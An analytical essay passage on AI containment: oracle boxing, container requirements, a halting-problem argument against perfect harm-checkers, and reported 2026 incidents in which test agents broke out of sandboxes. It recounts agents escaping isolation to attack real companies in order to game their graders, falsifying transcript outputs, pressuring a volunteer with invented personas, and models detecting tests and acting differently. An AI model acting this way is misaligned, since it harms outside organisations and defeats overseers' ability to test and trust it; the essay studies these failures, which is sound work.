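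The people who confine a system also have employers, customers and governments. One LessWrong contributor imagined a confined superintelligence that designs a drug for a mental illness, and asked how long its keepers could refuse it more freedom. Even if they refused, their board of directors might agree, or a system administrator might steal a backup. On this view, a superintelligence can't be confined for long if people outside badly want to talk to it. Yudkowsky's rules exclude these possibilities by letting one gatekeeper alone decide whether to release the system. I think a system is more likely to get out in one of these ways than through a two-hour conversation.

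### What a test has to let out

Testers could keep the system from persuading them by sealing it in a metal box and never reading its output, but then they would learn nothing from the test. Every useful test lets some information out to people who will act on it.

Testers can at least limit how much information a system sends out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is a single choice between two possibilities, and adding "undetermined" raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits. A probability to three significant figures has roughly a thousand possible values, or about 10 bits. A page of 2,000 characters, using only the alphabet and spaces, can carry about 9,500 bits. It is much harder to hide an argument, or a message to an accomplice, in ten bits than in a page.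 The limit also has to cover the whole test, since twenty yes-or-no answers can convey any one of about a million messages.

Restricting a system to yes-or-no answers limits how much information it can send, but not how much harm that information can do. If a company asks whether a drug is safe, a false "yes" is only one bit but could kill thousands of people. A tester who sees only these answers also learns very little about how the system writes software or deals with customers, which may be what she needs to know.

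Random checks can recover some of the lost trust. Testers ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. After the system has answered them all, the testers pick a thousand answers at random and check them thoroughly, so the system cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. If all thousand are right, the rule of three puts the error rate for the whole batch below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. However, people most want to ask a superintelligence questions they could not answer themselves, and a good record on checkable questions is only indirect evidence about its answers to those.

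The companion paper also suggests resetting the system after each run, which prevents some long-term plans, or running it in a simulated computer inside another simulated computer. Restricting what the system learns is less promising, because even a question reveals information. For example, people who ask how to repair a diesel engine probably have one. Researchers have also proposed an oracle that chooses each answer as though nobody would read it, and so has no reason to write persuasively. However, this depends on giving the system the right motive, and developers who could do that reliably would have less need to contain it.

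Boxing an oracle has an advantage over building an AI with good values, because people can more easily agree on the goal. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about what values to give an AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Testers can check part of that directly, for example by confirming that the program never opens a network connection during a test.

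### What a container must do

Babcock and colleagues use a thought experiment about the video game *Super Mario* to explain why an AI might break out of containment without any wish to escape. Suppose developers train a very capable AI to get the highest score it can. As it explores the game, it finds bugs that raise the score, as human players have, and treats them like any other feature of its world. One bug lets it alter the game's memory and set the score to the largest number that fits. If the software around the game can record a larger number, the AI has a reason to interfere with that software too. Once it does, it has broken out twice and received an enormous reward each time, and it is running on an ordinary server, where it may discover the internet.

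The story relies on a lot of assumptions about how such an AI would generalise, but it shows how a score could reward an escape that no one intended. Babcock and colleagues conclude that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". They give six requirements for a container.

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | The system sends or receives something its testers do not know about |
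| Records the system cannot alter | Testers see what the system wants them to see |
| Reliable checks during the run | The system carries on after doing something that should have stopped the test |
| Reproducible runs | Testers see odd behaviour once and cannot make it happen again to study it |
| Secure reset | Something left over from one test affects the next |
| Isolation between tests | Systems running at the same time exchange information |

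Only some of these are meant to keep the system in. Unalterable records and reproducible runs help testers trust their results, and the calculations about failure rates need both reset and isolation to keep the trials independent. Disconnecting the computer from every network, the most obvious precaution, removes many ways out, but it is not enough because the system could still tamper with the record of its own test.

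In 2016 Babcock and colleagues knew of no available software that met all six requirements. They thought engineers could build a container with several layers of barriers, using existing techniques and a few new parts. A system that broke through the innermost layer would meet another, and alarms in the outer layers would give testers time to shut it down. The layers may protect less than independent safeguards would, because an AI that gets through the first is likely to be good at getting through the second.

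A system can also get past the layers of containment without breaking any of them. Its output has to cross every layer to reach the testers, so an answer that persuades someone to run a harmful program achieves as much as several successful attacks. Babcock and colleagues think that an untrusted system above some level of intelligence should not have two-way conversations with people at all. Above a still higher level, they think testers should treat even log files with great care.

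### The cost of strict containment

Babcock and colleagues also sort containment measures by how much they hamper a system's development and use. Light measures take about as much effort as using an extra software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the system or its development. Heavy ones, such as restricting all output to a few multiple-choice answers, severely reduce its usefulness. They thought light measures were enough for the AI research of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves.

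timtyler described safety as an economic trade-off, in which people can usually have a lot of it if they are prepared to pay. The difficulty is that the developer pays for the container, in slower research and a less useful product, while most of the people it protects are outsiders who pay nothing. A firm that accepts heavy containment may also lose to one that doesn't. This is timtyler's own argument about competition, turned against him: he said that a project without ordinary testing would lose, but the same pressure favours a project with the cheapest testing it can get away with. Babcock and colleagues thought that the measures proposed before theirs were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt.

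Somebody therefore has to change the incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor want liability rules that would make a developer pay for the damage if its agent escaped. A better sandbox might cost the developer less than that damage. Liability works less well for very large harms, because no company can pay more than it owns. A rule that applied to every developer would deal with the competition between them, but it would have to reach developers in other countries too.

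Strict containment has another drawback for agents that act on the internet. Testers can give a travel agent program a copy of the web, but the copy will lack most of the unusual pages and hostile people that the program will encounter later. If they give it the real web, it is no longer contained. Many developers will want a compromise, such as a short list of permitted sites, and will have to accept some risk and some uncertainty about how the program will behave after testing.

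### A proof that no perfect harm-checker exists

The difficulties so far have been practical. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle. They begin with the most favourable case, in which experts examine a superintelligence inside a perfect box, and ask whether the experts could ever be certain that it was safe to let out.

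Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, which reads a program's text and uses Halt to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt predicts that the program stops, and stops otherwise. When Contrary is given its own text, whatever Halt predicts about it will be false, so Halt cannot exist.

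Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D). For every program R and every input D, it finishes in a finite time and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.

2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that definitely harms people.

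3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.

4. Use the harm-checker on HaltHarm. If it reports harm, T halts on I, and if it reports no harm, T runs forever.

5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for every program and every input. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose, for example, that T is a program that checks these numbers in order and stops if it finds an exception. HaltHarm would then be dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect harm-checker would have to settle a question that mathematicians spent centuries on.

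Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world. Under those assumptions, checking the machine would mean checking arbitrary programs, which the proof shows is impossible.

### Why particular programs can still be checked

The proof is correct, but it supports much less than the paper's title claims. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply accepts that no procedure can judge every possible program, but points out that engineers need to judge only the programs they intend to run. Some programs are entirely predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove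 every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

Later work on an example from Alfonseca and colleagues' paper supports CSER. The example is the busy beaver problem, which concerns how much a very simple computer can do before it stops. No general method solves it for machines of every size. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine that stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. It analyzed the difficult machines individually, which the theorem does not rule out. Larger machines can be far harder. The six-state record cited in the 2021 paper is a run of more than 10^36,534 steps.

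Testers also don't need a checker that always gives a verdict. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if its controller stops it when there is reason to predict harm and *allows it otherwise*. Without the second requirement, the contradiction disappears. A checker could spend up to an hour searching for a proof that a program is safe. If it finds one, the program may run. Otherwise the program stays off, even though it may be harmless. Such a checker always finishes, and it never approves a dangerous program, provided that its rules of proof are sound and its definition of danger is right. It would refuse HaltHarm in the Goldbach case unless it could prove the conjecture within the hour.

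A checker also has to trade safety against usefulness, since one that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. How much a better checker would approve is a practical question that computability theory doesn't settle.

A time limit also weakens the example. If testers stop every run of T after a billion steps, the checker can find out whether HaltHarm will reach its harmful part by running T in isolation for a billion steps. More generally, the proof is about ideal computers with unlimited memory and time. It also assumes that T can do no harm while it is isolated. If a box had no output at all, nobody would need to predict what the system inside might do, so the theorem is about deciding what to let out.

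Alfonseca and colleagues make some of these concessions themselves. They say that in the best case people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", a qualification that did not appear when Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) first circulated the argument. They also mention formal verification, Russell's remedy for the Pentium fault, but they think it would not help here because it works only for restricted kinds of program, and a superintelligence would have to deal with the whole world. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This reply was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now that agents routinely write and run new programs. Developers could require each new program to pass the checker, but they would have to accept its refusals.

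In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, and he regards boxing as at best a temporary measure. But he accepts that people can verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, and he says explicitly that his argument is about the worst kind of system, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. All the systems people have tested so far fall somewhere in the wide range between these two.

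Verifying a large language model still runs into Russell's problem, that nobody can write the specification. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that no one foresees. The container is a better candidate for proof. People design it deliberately, it can be fairly small, and "passes nothing to the network" is much easier to specify than harmlessness. CSER mentions that researchers have already proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. A proof of that kind would cover the container's software, but not hardware faults or the judgement of the people who read the output.

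## Containment failures during AI tests in 2026

Even a container with proven software depends on the people who configure and watch it. In another LessWrong discussion with timtyler, a commenter predicted that after a thousand uneventful experiments, safety procedures would feel completely unnecessary and somebody would turn off the firewalls to look at Facebook. timtyler compared an escaped machine to an escaped convict, who may do some damage but doesn't build an empire.

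In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests often enough for both claims to be checked. In one case, the agents got past a barrier that the developer expected to hold. In several others, people had set up the barrier incorrectly, and in one they had deliberately left it out.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It switched off some of their usual safeguards to find the limit of their abilities, and ran them as agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Between 11 and 13 July some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's working systems, obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four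 private collections of source code.

OpenAI let three outside investigators in for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

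The agents were trying to pass their test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own trials, and many of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another. The agents were trying to get the program that marked their work to pass them anyway, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Ten years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had imagined an AI breaking out of *Super Mario* only to get a higher score. John_Maxwell's argument requires a system with goals that escape would serve, and in this case a good score on an ordinary test was such a goal.

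Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All were small, obvious trials of the technique, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs given to its graders or monitors. The two accounts may be compatible, since a log can accurately record a false output. Either way, agents that should have been separate worked together, and testers could not trust every transcript. Two of Babcock and colleagues' six requirements for a container were therefore at least partly unmet.

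The investigation has weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important without a note in the text.

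Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while following up an alert from its own monitoring, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its agents.

OpenAI could have found out earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same kind of cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The company took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

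Those dates are a problem for timtyler's answer to John_Maxwell that testers who find a problem redesign the test. OpenAI did redesign its test, and the redesign lasted about a day. But the agents had no lasting success. Hugging Face detected them, and OpenAI shut them down and rebuilt the systems they had compromised. This is what timtyler expected to happen to a machine that got loose.

### One contractor and four developers

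On 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the incident public, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

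Irregular, a cybersecurity firm in Tel Aviv, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the machines were online. In the exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve secret information. One of the fictional companies had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs Claude attacked the real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In a fifth run, a model published malicious software in a public library of programs. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

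The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest model, a research version, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Telling the models that they had no internet access probably made matters worse, because it gave them a reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

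Other developers had the same trouble with Irregular's tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tracks these incidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI's account of a model that attacked a real website because its fictional target had the same name. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes these configuration errors from OpenAI's July case, in which an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw.

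In tests that Irregular ran in May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Google told the three companies but said it had no need to announce the incidents publicly, because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified its target as a real company.

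Irregular told the developers about the fault in late July and has since corrected it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A spokesperson said that Google's problem was the same one that affected the others. The incidents at four developers are therefore better evidence about one contractor's mistake than about how well four separate barriers work. The failures were also correlated, because all the developers relied on the same firm and missed the same fault.

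Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the Google case to human error, which seems to explain the other cases too. Engineers know how to check whether a machine is online. These cases therefore favour timtyler's view that testing AI is ordinary engineering, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a properly built barrier would have held. Ordinary engineering, however, improves because people hear about each other's failures. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had published its own, while Google did not disclose for about two months a fault that other firms might have shared.

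### A test with the internet left on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure what the agents could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

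In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured the volunteer whose approval it needed, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of external harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

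No agent tried to break into AISI's other systems, so the sandbox worked in that respect. But AISI had relied on the agents' own restraint to protect the outside world, and it misjudged what they would do. That makes the case harder to dismiss as a configuration error. AISI had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which led the agents to think there was no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

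The incident supports John_Maxwell's worry that people don't always notice what they have overlooked. But AISI's monitoring, an alert volunteer and a quick shutdown kept the incident small, which supports timtyler's view.

### Incidents during training

Several incidents took place while developers were training agents rather than testing them. Training and testing use much the same software, since both give an agent tasks and score the results. Willison's list includes a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of programs. Other OpenAI agents, which were given controlled access to the web for research tasks, spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Outside researchers revealed both incidents in September.

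The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records. In October it reported that OpenAI agents had edited some of its pages, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

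### Did safety procedures come to feel unnecessary?

The LessWrong commenter was right that people would make mistakes, but only partly right about why. AISI fits the prediction best, because a run of harmless tests had made a precaution seem unnecessary. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. AISI's problematic test runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

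Complacency explains OpenAI's failure less well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The decision to let the test continue on 27 June looks like complacency, but OpenAI's report doesn't give the reasons for it. Complacency is a poor explanation for the failures at Anthropic and Irregular, because each firm was wrong about whether the barrier was there, and nobody at either seems to have thought it unnecessary.

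The commenter did not foresee that testers would remove safeguards because a test required it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all switched off protections that their customers or the public would normally have had, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. This is a better reason than wanting to look at Facebook, and it will remain even when people are more careful.

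timtyler's convicts have fared well as a comparison so far. Every incident was survivable, and none led to anything like an empire. But police look for an escaped convict because they know that he is missing. Nobody was looking for Claude between April and July, and the organisations it broke into had not noticed. None of these systems was a superintelligence, either, so their failure to do lasting damage is weak evidence about what one would do.

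### Why these cases give no failure rate

It is tempting to work out how often agents escape. Only a few of the tests have published totals, and the results vary enormously.

| Test | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions outside | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 3% |

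AISI's overall share is nearly two thousand times Anthropic's, mostly because the test conditions differed. AISI deliberately gave all its agents internet access. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have had internet access, and its post doesn't give the number that actually did, so readers can't tell how often Claude attacked outsiders when it was connected.

AISI's runs were not independent either, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. That earlier agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort. The 21 per cent figure for Mythos 5 comes from those 43 runs and is therefore a poor guide to other runs.

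Most other tests in 2026 have no public total. Some incidents have also gone unnoticed, and companies know about others but have not disclosed them, as was the case with Google's until September.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test on 20 July. Five days later it halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for agents that run risky code. OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and testing.

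The new rule for handling alerts may matter more. In June, staff received an alert but let the test run. Under the new rule, they should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for. Willison quotes the company's chief strategy officer as saying in October that it had since added further monitoring, which lets staff stop training at once if a model goes online without permission.

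Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that it also paused AI training, tightened security and reorganised. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution. These measures take little effort compared with the containers that Babcock and colleagues proposed, and they would probably have prevented much of what happened.

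Outsiders know less about whether the larger changes work. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

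In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. OpenAI also called for safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would have to show that their work is safe, whereas previously somebody had to show that it was dangerous. How well this works would depend largely on who judges the argument. On 7 July, for example, OpenAI could have written a respectable safety case for restarting its tests, citing two days of repairs and a monitoring system that had just caught a problem, but its agents were on the internet the next day.

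## Systems that can tell when they are being tested

Even if the container holds, the records are accurate and nobody forgets to disconnect the network, John_Maxwell's question from 2012 is still open: what happens if the machine realises that it is in a test and behaves differently than it would outside? The testers then have an accurate record of misleading behaviour. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. A system can have it without acting any differently.

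### Bostrom's sandbox argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the objection in 2014, in a passage that *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) quotes. Bostrom imagines testers who watch an AI in a sandbox and let it out only if it behaves in a friendly and responsible way. He objects that friendly and unfriendly AIs would both have reason to behave that way, because good behaviour in the box is "a convergent instrumental goal". An instrumental goal is a means to something else, and it is convergent if agents with very different final aims all have reason to pursue it. For example, prisoners who want parole have reason to be polite to the parole board whether they plan to obey the law or rob a bank. Bostrom expects an unfriendly AI to behave well until people are too weak to stop it, and he calls the change that follows a "treacherous turn".

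For the argument to hold, a system must be more than clever. It must also care about what happens after the test, understand that its release depends on its conduct, and expect to gain more by waiting than by acting now. It then has to keep up the act for as long as the testing lasts, which may be thousands of runs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait in this way, since they broke the rules while the test was still running. A sandbox test can expose systems like that, but not one that is waiting, because it looks exactly like a safe system until it breaks the rules.

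Some people told Muehlhauser that they found a treacherous turn unrealistic, apparently even for a superintelligence. He answered with a case from about twenty years earlier involving systems with no intelligence.

### Beating a test without intelligence

The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. To learn how they coped with frequent mutations, he had to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, then replicate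 quickly again once the test was over.

Some mutants happened to halt when they received those inputs, and they survived the test while relatives that looked faster did not. Training a language model is similar in one respect, since it strengthens whatever led to a high score. If a model scores better when it works out how it is being scored, training can strengthen that habit without anyone intending it.

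In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road, where some cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with the software. Engineers had deliberately programmed it to recognise the test, so it did not need to understand regulators or pollution. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post mentions the scandal and expects people to keep building systems like this deliberately. An AI developer who profits from a good test result could likewise train a model to recognise the test.

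People discovered both deceptions by measuring what happened outside the test. Researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment, and Ofria could see replication rates climbing in his main population. Testers can rely on this method when the behaviour outside the test is visible and the damage it does before they find it is tolerable. The method would work too late against Bostrom's unfriendly AI, which would show nothing unusual until people could no longer do anything about it.

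### What a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a test loses when unsafe systems can detect it. Suppose that testers begin with a 10 per cent chance that a system is unsafe. Safe systems pass the test 95 per cent of the time, and unsafe ones pass 20 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass, while 100 are unsafe and 20 of those pass. So 875 systems pass, of which 20 are unsafe:

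P(unsafe given a pass) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

The pass has cut the chance from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent, which makes it a useful test.

Now suppose the unsafe systems detect the test and behave well, so 94 per cent of them pass. Then 949 systems pass, of which 94 are unsafe, and the chance that a passing system is unsafe is 9.9 per cent. The testers have learned almost nothing. If unsafe systems detect the test only half the time, the chance is somewhere in between.

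| How often unsafe systems detect the test | Share of unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a system which passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 57% | 6.3% |
| Always | 94% | 9.9% |

Repeating a test that unsafe systems can detect does little to make it more reliable. If unsafe systems pass a test 20 per cent of the time, a system that passes twice independently has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being unsafe. If they detect the test and pass 94 per cent of the time, a system that passes ten times in a row still has about a 9.1 per cent chance of being unsafe. Failing the detectable test is also weaker evidence that a system is unsafe. A system that fails the good test has a 64 per cent chance of being unsafe, compared with only about 12 per cent for one that fails the detectable test, because most of those failures are safe systems failing by accident.

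Bostrom's argument describes the extreme case, in which safe and unsafe systems pass a test equally often, so passing is no evidence of safety. With any real test, testers don't know how often unsafe systems pass. They can train some models to be unsafe on purpose and count how many the test catches, but these models may be easier to catch than one that became unsafe without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrate this problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1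 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

The improvement could mean that the newest model stays inside sandboxes more reliably, or that it recognises when it is being tested on this. Another result supports the first explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced such suspicions less often and still escaped in only 3.3 per cent of scenarios, so suspicion is probably not the main reason for the low figure. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring during training, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

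### How often models notice

Researchers can ask a model whether it is looking at a test. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents doing tasks, but even the best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77 on ordinary chats. Two human reviewers scored higher, with 0.996 on agent transcripts and 0.81 on chats. The models also often mistook real use for tests. The study measured whether models could recognize tests when asked, and they might not do so unprompted while working on a task.

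Other researchers therefore read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions a test unprompted. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, says in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that an early model did this in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Apollo and OpenAI then studied OpenAI's model o3, and OpenAI gave Apollo access to the model's reasoning. Their September 2025 paper compared earlier and later versions of the model from a single stretch of training. The share of alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) in which it mentioned alignment testing rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In separate training meant to make the model better behaved, its awareness of being tested at least doubled.

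*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the rise to 20.6 per cent happened during a stretch of training that OpenAI had designed to improve the model's abilities and that included no alignment tests. The model never mentioned an alignment test when the researchers tested its ordinary abilities, so it had not just become suspicious of everything. The 2025 study also found that o3's remarks about tests causally affected how often it misbehaved.

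Later models have mostly scored higher. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* puts that model at about 13 per cent. In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, published results from a well-known set of fictional scenarios in which somebody threatens a model's goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 per cent for evaluation awareness, and that Chinese models had risen from near zero within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) puts one of them, Kimi K2.6, at 60 per cent. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

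Each of these percentages describes one model on one set of tasks, so readers shouldn't treat them as a single trend. Neo's scenarios are dramatic, and a model might doubt them for the same reason a person would. The figures can be tiny on less dramatic tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models voiced awareness less than 5 per cent of the time under every condition. The counts also depend on judgement. In one *EvalDetectBench* (2026) transcript, a model has to build a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, with a notice that somebody will grade its final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called the exchange artificial because of the notice, while GPT-5.4 took it for ordinary business.

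All of these counts miss models that notice a test but don't mention it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A year earlier, the company had tried to investigate unspoken awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and weakened them while the model worked. The model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement.

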